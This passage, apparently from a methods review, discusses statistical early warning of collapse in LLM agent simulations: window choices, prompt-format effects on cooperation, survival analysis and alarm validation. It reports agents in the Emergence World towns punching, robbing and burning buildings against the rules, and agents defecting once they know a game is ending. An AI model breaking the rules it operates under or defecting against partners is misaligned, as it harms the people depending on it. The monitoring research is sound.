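Researchers with only one run can compare it with artificial series. Dakos and colleagues generated theirs from a fitted model. *Monitoring resilience in bursts* instead uses a Fourier transform, which breaks the series into waves of different frequencies. Shifting each wave by a random amount and adding the waves together produces a new series with the same overall correlation structure but no systematic change over time.

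A small p-value from a comparison with surrogates is evidence that the series isn't stationary, but a scheduled price jump, a shrinking group or a model update could produce the same result without a tipping point. Comparing the run with harmless replicates is a stricter test because they include the ordinary changes that surrogates leave out.

Repeating the analysis with several window lengths can help identify a single event. If a price is constant except for one jump, its variance stays above zero for 19 rounds with a 20-round window and for 39 rounds with a 40-round window. A bump in variance whose duration depends on the window length like this probably comes from one sudden change. Gradual erosion should produce a rise at about the same stage of the run with any reasonable window, although later with longer ones.

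The whooping cough results were consistent for windows between 15% and 55% of the series, but the direction of some trends depended on the smoothing method, so agreement between windows is not enough to establish a result. A researcher should also vary the smoothing and report how many combinations of window and smoothing method show a rise.

### Prompts that change the baseline

Replicates are useful as a reference only if their prompts are the same too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They told every agent to be strategic and maximise its own payoff, and varied only the format of these instructions, with 30 runs per format.

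GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given instructions as a bulleted list rather than as plain prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An alarm for falling cooperation that was calibrated on GPT-5.2 runs with prose instructions would probably go off in harmless runs with a bulleted list. An alarm calibrated on the bulleted version could miss a serious loss of cooperation in the prose version, because the reduced level might still look normal.

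Changing how the history of the game was presented had a smaller effect, usually shifting cooperation by less than 10 percentage points. That is mildly reassuring for runs in which software reformats the agents' memories, but the test covered only one short game. Testing a single model is also not enough, since a researcher who had used only DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting was harmless.

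These findings make it risky to borrow a baseline from another study, even one with the same rules and model. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose replacing an agent's baseline whenever its model changes, and they require new validation when its instructions change. Repeating 20 or 30 harmless runs after each such change is a reasonable precaution if a run costs a few dollars. For a large community that runs for hundreds of rounds, the cost may limit how often designers can change a prompt and still have a usable alarm.

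## Runs that end before a trend resolves

Repeated harmless runs can correct for changing conditions only in the rounds they cover, and most agent simulations have few rounds. GovSim stops after 12, Rivera and colleagues stopped after 14, partly to save money, and Payne's deadline games lasted at most 20. A danger that builds slowly may barely have started by then.

Cost is a common reason for stopping early. *AgentSchool* (2026), which presents an education simulation, relates a simulation's budget to the number of agents, the simulated time, the length of each step and the average cost of one agent's step. Running replicates multiplies the total. Steps can also become more expensive during a run if agents reread the whole transcript each time. If every round adds the same amount of text, a 120-round run requires about 93 times as much reading as a 12-round run, unless the software summarises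 old rounds.

Researchers often have to choose between running a simulation for longer and repeating it. The forecasting simulations in *SocioVerse2* (2026) cover years of economic data, 75 months in one case, but each ran only once because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. Hansen and colleagues ran five replicates of each setting in their energy simulation, and many of their results still varied widely between runs.

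### The smallest trend a short run can reveal

With 12 independent rounds, Kendall's tau must reach about 0.45 for two-sided 5% significance, which without ties means a rise in at least 48 of the 66 pairs of rounds. The next table gives the same threshold for other run lengths. Its last column shows how far a steadily rising measurement must climb for a test of the least-squares slope to detect the rise in 80% of runs. The climb is given in standard deviations of the measurement's round-to-round noise.

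| Rounds | Smallest significant tau | Total rise detected in 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

A 12-round run can therefore reveal a large, steady change but will miss most moderate ones. Positive autocorrelation makes detection harder still by shrinking the effective sample size. Live detectors do not solve this problem. The CUSUM described earlier takes about eight rounds to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so the shift would have to begin by about round four to be detected before the run ends.

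Short runs are a bigger problem for rolling-window statistics. A six-round window leaves seven values in a 12-round run, and only the first and last windows share no rounds. Even with independent measurements, the variance in the last window must be about seven times the variance in the first for the difference to be significant. An autocorrelation estimated from six values has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 could easily be noise.

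Slow recovery is also hard to detect in a short window. A recovery rate of 0.05 per round means a recovery time of 20 rounds, which is how long a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size. After 12 rounds, 55% of the deviation remains, and the series looks more like a trend than like fluctuations around a steady state. If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.05 while the noise stays the same, the true variance rises twentyfold, from 0.5 to 10. But a slow system doesn't move far in six rounds, so the variance measured within a six-round window rises on average only from 0.41 to 1.08. This 2.6-fold increase is far below the sevenfold increase needed for significance.

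### Treating an intact run as unfinished

If a simulated fishery still has fish when the run ends at round 12, it might have collapsed in round 13. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that it stopped before the outcome had occurred or been ruled out. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the information in censored runs without assuming how they would have ended.

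Suppose a researcher runs ten replicates of a simulated fishery. Eight have a horizon of 12 rounds, and two, from an earlier pilot, have a horizon of 8. One run collapses in round 3, two in round 5 and one in round 9. Both pilot runs reach the end of round 8 without collapsing, and the remaining four reach the end of round 12.

| Round | Runs still under observation | Collapses | Hazard | Estimated share surviving |
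|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 56% |

The hazard is the probability of collapse in a round among runs that have survived until then. Multiplying the shares of runs that survive each round gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival, here 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.56. The two pilot runs count as survivors until round 8 and then leave the calculation. Counting them as survivors to round 12 would give 0.60, and discarding them would give 0.50.

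Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses Greenwood's formula to calculate confidence intervals for the survival curves of language-model agents. For the fishery, the formula gives a 95% interval from 23% to 89%.

A simpler approach is to assign a made-up failure time to runs that never fail. *SODE* (2026), which studies when agents first betray a partner, records "no betrayal" as one round after the horizon. This preserves the order of the runs, but it makes any average depend on when the researcher stopped them. The restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the survival curve up to a stated round, makes that dependence explicit. For the fishery, it is 9.3 rounds out of a possible 12.

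The estimates are valid only if runs stop for reasons unrelated to the danger. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) requires a horizon fixed by design rather than one that depends on how the run is going. A researcher who ends quiet runs early to save money breaks this condition. Software that stops a run when the transcript gets too long also breaks it if agents write more during a quarrel. Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations suggests that few could support this kind of analysis, because 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure and 90 did not report whether agents knew their budget.

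Some runs end in an event, such as a peace treaty, that makes the harmful outcome impossible. These runs are not censored, because continuing them would not have led to that outcome. Bouke's method gives each ending its own hazard. If a crisis has a 1% chance of a nuclear strike and a 1% chance of peace in every round, about 9% of runs end in a strike within ten rounds. If both chances are 10%, the figure is 45%. With no time limit it would be 50% in both cases, so percentages measured at different horizons can't be compared directly.

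The hazard is the chance that an agent fails at a given step if it has not failed already, and how it changes over a run shows whether early rounds are a fair guide to later ones. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the marshmallow test. An agent could take one reward at any of 20 steps or receive two by waiting until the end. In 84,540 runs, about one agent in six gave in, and 6.2% did so at the first step. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly constant low hazard. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked twice, the second time late in the run. A ten-step version of the test could have made those two models look much safer than they were.

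### No collapse in ten runs

If the probability of collapse within the horizon is p, the probability that ten independent runs all survive is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest value that is still reasonably compatible with ten intact runs:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

This 95% bound also applied to the alarm that stayed silent in ten harmless runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Many of the 100% survival rates in the fishery experiments come from five runs, for which the bound is 45%. For more than 30 runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so it would be about 3% after 100 intact runs.

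*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough the detection was, and how many patients were studied and for how long. The length of observation matters just as much for simulations, because the 26% covers only the rounds that ran. Extending it to later rounds requires an assumption about the hazard, which is the probability that an intact run collapses in a given round. If the hazard were constant, ten intact 12-round runs would be consistent with a hazard of up to 2.5% per round, which compounds to a 92% probability of collapse over 100 rounds. If the hazard can rise with time, as it would in a slowly eroding community, the ten runs set no limit on the probability of collapse after round 12.

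### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the longer experiments with language-model agents. Five simulated towns, with ten agents each, were set to run for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could move around, publish and vote on laws. They could also punch or rob each other and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited these crimes. Each agent's energy fell constantly. Recharging it cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others that they had achieved something. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it.

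The researchers ran each town several times and reported one representative run of each. They found that the general pattern was consistent across runs, but did not publish how much the runs varied. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web page about the same study, gives the crime totals.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
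| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (the town lasted about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |

Crime in the Grok town began within hours, with agents punching, threatening and robbing each other in retaliation, and every agent was dead within about four days. In the Gemini town, crime accumulated at a fairly steady pace and was still rising when the run stopped, but nobody died. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes per day.

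Crimes came sooner in the Grok town, however. The paper's only published daily figures come from an automated classifier, which overcounted because it also flagged failed attempts and mentions of crimes. By the fourth date in the log, it had flagged 315 actions in the Grok town and 131 in the Gemini town. But over its last seven days the Gemini town averaged 73 flags a day, close to the Grok town's 79 over its first four. A crime alarm set to catch the Grok collapse could therefore have gone off late in the Gemini run, where all ten agents survived to the end. Because the Gemini run is censored, we don't know whether that would have been a false alarm.

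The GPT-5-mini town shows the danger of relying on one trend. All of its agents died because they failed to do what was necessary to stay alive, yet the town had only two crimes and looked almost as peaceful as the Claude town. No test on the crime series could have detected this problem, however long the run or sensitive the statistic. A researcher could instead have used each agent's energy and credits to estimate how many days it had left, since energy falls constantly and recharging costs credits.

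Akkil and colleagues define collapse as fewer than half of the agents remaining operational. By that definition, the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns collapsed, and the Claude and Gemini towns survived. Pairing each collapsed town with each surviving one gives six pairs, and the collapsed town had more crimes in three of them. This is an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Five towns are far too few to measure predictive skill, and agents that live longer have more time to commit crimes, but the totals don't support using crime as a general warning of collapse.

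A falling crime rate could mislead too. In the mixed town, the count rose steeply until 8 April, the eleventh date in the log, and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents' behaviour had reached saturation or that they had developed some restraint. Emergence AI's page offers a simpler clue: seven of the ten agents died around the time the count levelled off. The dead commit no crimes, so a researcher would need the rate per living agent to tell restraint from depopulation. (The counts themselves are uncertain, since the paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 crimes for this town, not 352.)

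Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week and that their final character was essentially fixed by then. They conclude that predicting long-term outcomes from a short early period looks "tractable". The evidence for this is thin. They did not build a predictor or test one on new runs. All the agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died within the first week, so a first-week measurement would have described those outcomes instead of predicting them. Because each town used a different model or mixture, one could have predicted the representative outcomes from the model or mixture alone. A fair test would need many towns with the same model and different endings.

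Emergence AI also argues on its page that agent societies hit tipping points and fail all at once, perhaps too quickly for anyone to monitor and intervene. Such sudden failure would make early warning harder, but the published evidence doesn't establish it either. Nobody measured recovery rates, and the mixed town ended between the two extremes, with three survivors.

### Which remedy solves which problem

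More replicates reduce the uncertainty about what happens within the horizon. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 replicates of a 30-day online forum, so this is feasible for at least some simulations. Thirty runs without a collapse would lower the bound from 26% to about 10%. Averaging replicates also makes smaller trends detectable, provided the runs share them. With 25 replicates of 12 rounds, the detectable rise falls from 2.9 standard deviations to about 0.6. These improvements don't help an alarm that has to work from a single live run, and they provide no evidence about what happens after round 12.

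The obvious way to study later rounds is to run the simulation longer, using cheaper agents to limit the cost. Akkil and colleagues did this by choosing the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of models. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* also suggests using fewer agents, calling the language model less often, or replacing it with a simpler program that imitates its decisions. But cheaper agents may behave differently. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, while smaller models behaved the same either way. Before relying on cheap agents for rounds 13 to 100, a researcher should at least check that they behave like the expensive ones over the first 12.

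Longer runs can also yield less information per round than expected. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated people's daily lives for 60 days and found that language models tended to fall into repetitive routines, even when told to produce varied behaviour. Such repetition could raise autocorrelation even when the system is not becoming less stable. Sometimes the extra length is unnecessary. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to increase a cash balance over 500 simulated days, also ran a 50-day version, and every model evaluated still finished with less money than it started with.

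Restarting runs from saved late states provides more observations of the dangerous part of a run. Suppose 10% of fisheries fall to half their stock and 10% of those go on to collapse, for an overall risk of 1%. Two hundred complete runs would contain about two collapses. The researcher could instead run 100 fisheries until they reach half stock or finish, save the ten or so that reach it, and start ten copies of each. That would give about ten collapses for a similar amount of computing. The saved states need to come from several runs, because 100 copies of one fishery would show only what follows from that fishery's history. Building a depleted fishery by hand would take even less computing, but its agents, like those in CIVA's small communities, would have no memory of a decline.

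None of these methods deals with agents that change their behaviour because they know when the run will end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) analysed 7,668 ten-round games played by 25 models. Some models cooperated to the end, some hardly ever cooperated, and others cooperated in most games in round nine but in fewer than 10% in round ten. In the last group, cooperation drops because the game is about to end, not because trust has gradually declined. The change can start a little earlier. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent began to take more than its cooperative share in round nine and stopped cooperating completely in the final round.

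Hiding the end date largely removes this problem. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), players saw the current round number but not the horizon (the total number of rounds), and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and last round. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly tells agents that the number of rounds is unknown, although the software stops after ten. Another option is to end the run with a fixed probability after each round, as *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) did. A random ending is also a valid form of censoring, because it doesn't depend on what the agents do. But with a 10% chance of stopping after each round, only 28% of runs would last more than 12 rounds. Agents can also take the odds into account. Gemini mentioned the horizon in 65% of its explanations when the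 chance of stopping was 10%, and in 99% when it was 75%.

If an alarm sounds in round 10 and the run ends in round 12 without a collapse, the researcher doesn't know whether the alarm was false or early. Extending the flagged runs would settle this, but the researcher also has to extend a random sample of unflagged runs to find collapses that the alarm missed.

Suppose 100 runs reach round 12 without collapsing, and the alarm has sounded in ten of them. The researcher extends those ten, plus 18 chosen at random from the other 90, to round 60. Six of the flagged runs collapse, and so do two of the 18. Each unflagged run in the sample represents five, so the alarm missed an estimated ten collapses. It caught about 6 of 16, or 38%, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Without the weighting, it would appear to have caught six of eight. The estimate is rough, because two collapses in 18 runs are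 compatible with anything from 2 to about 31 in the full 90. A larger random sample would narrow that range. The weights would not be valid if the researcher instead chose the unflagged runs that looked most interesting.
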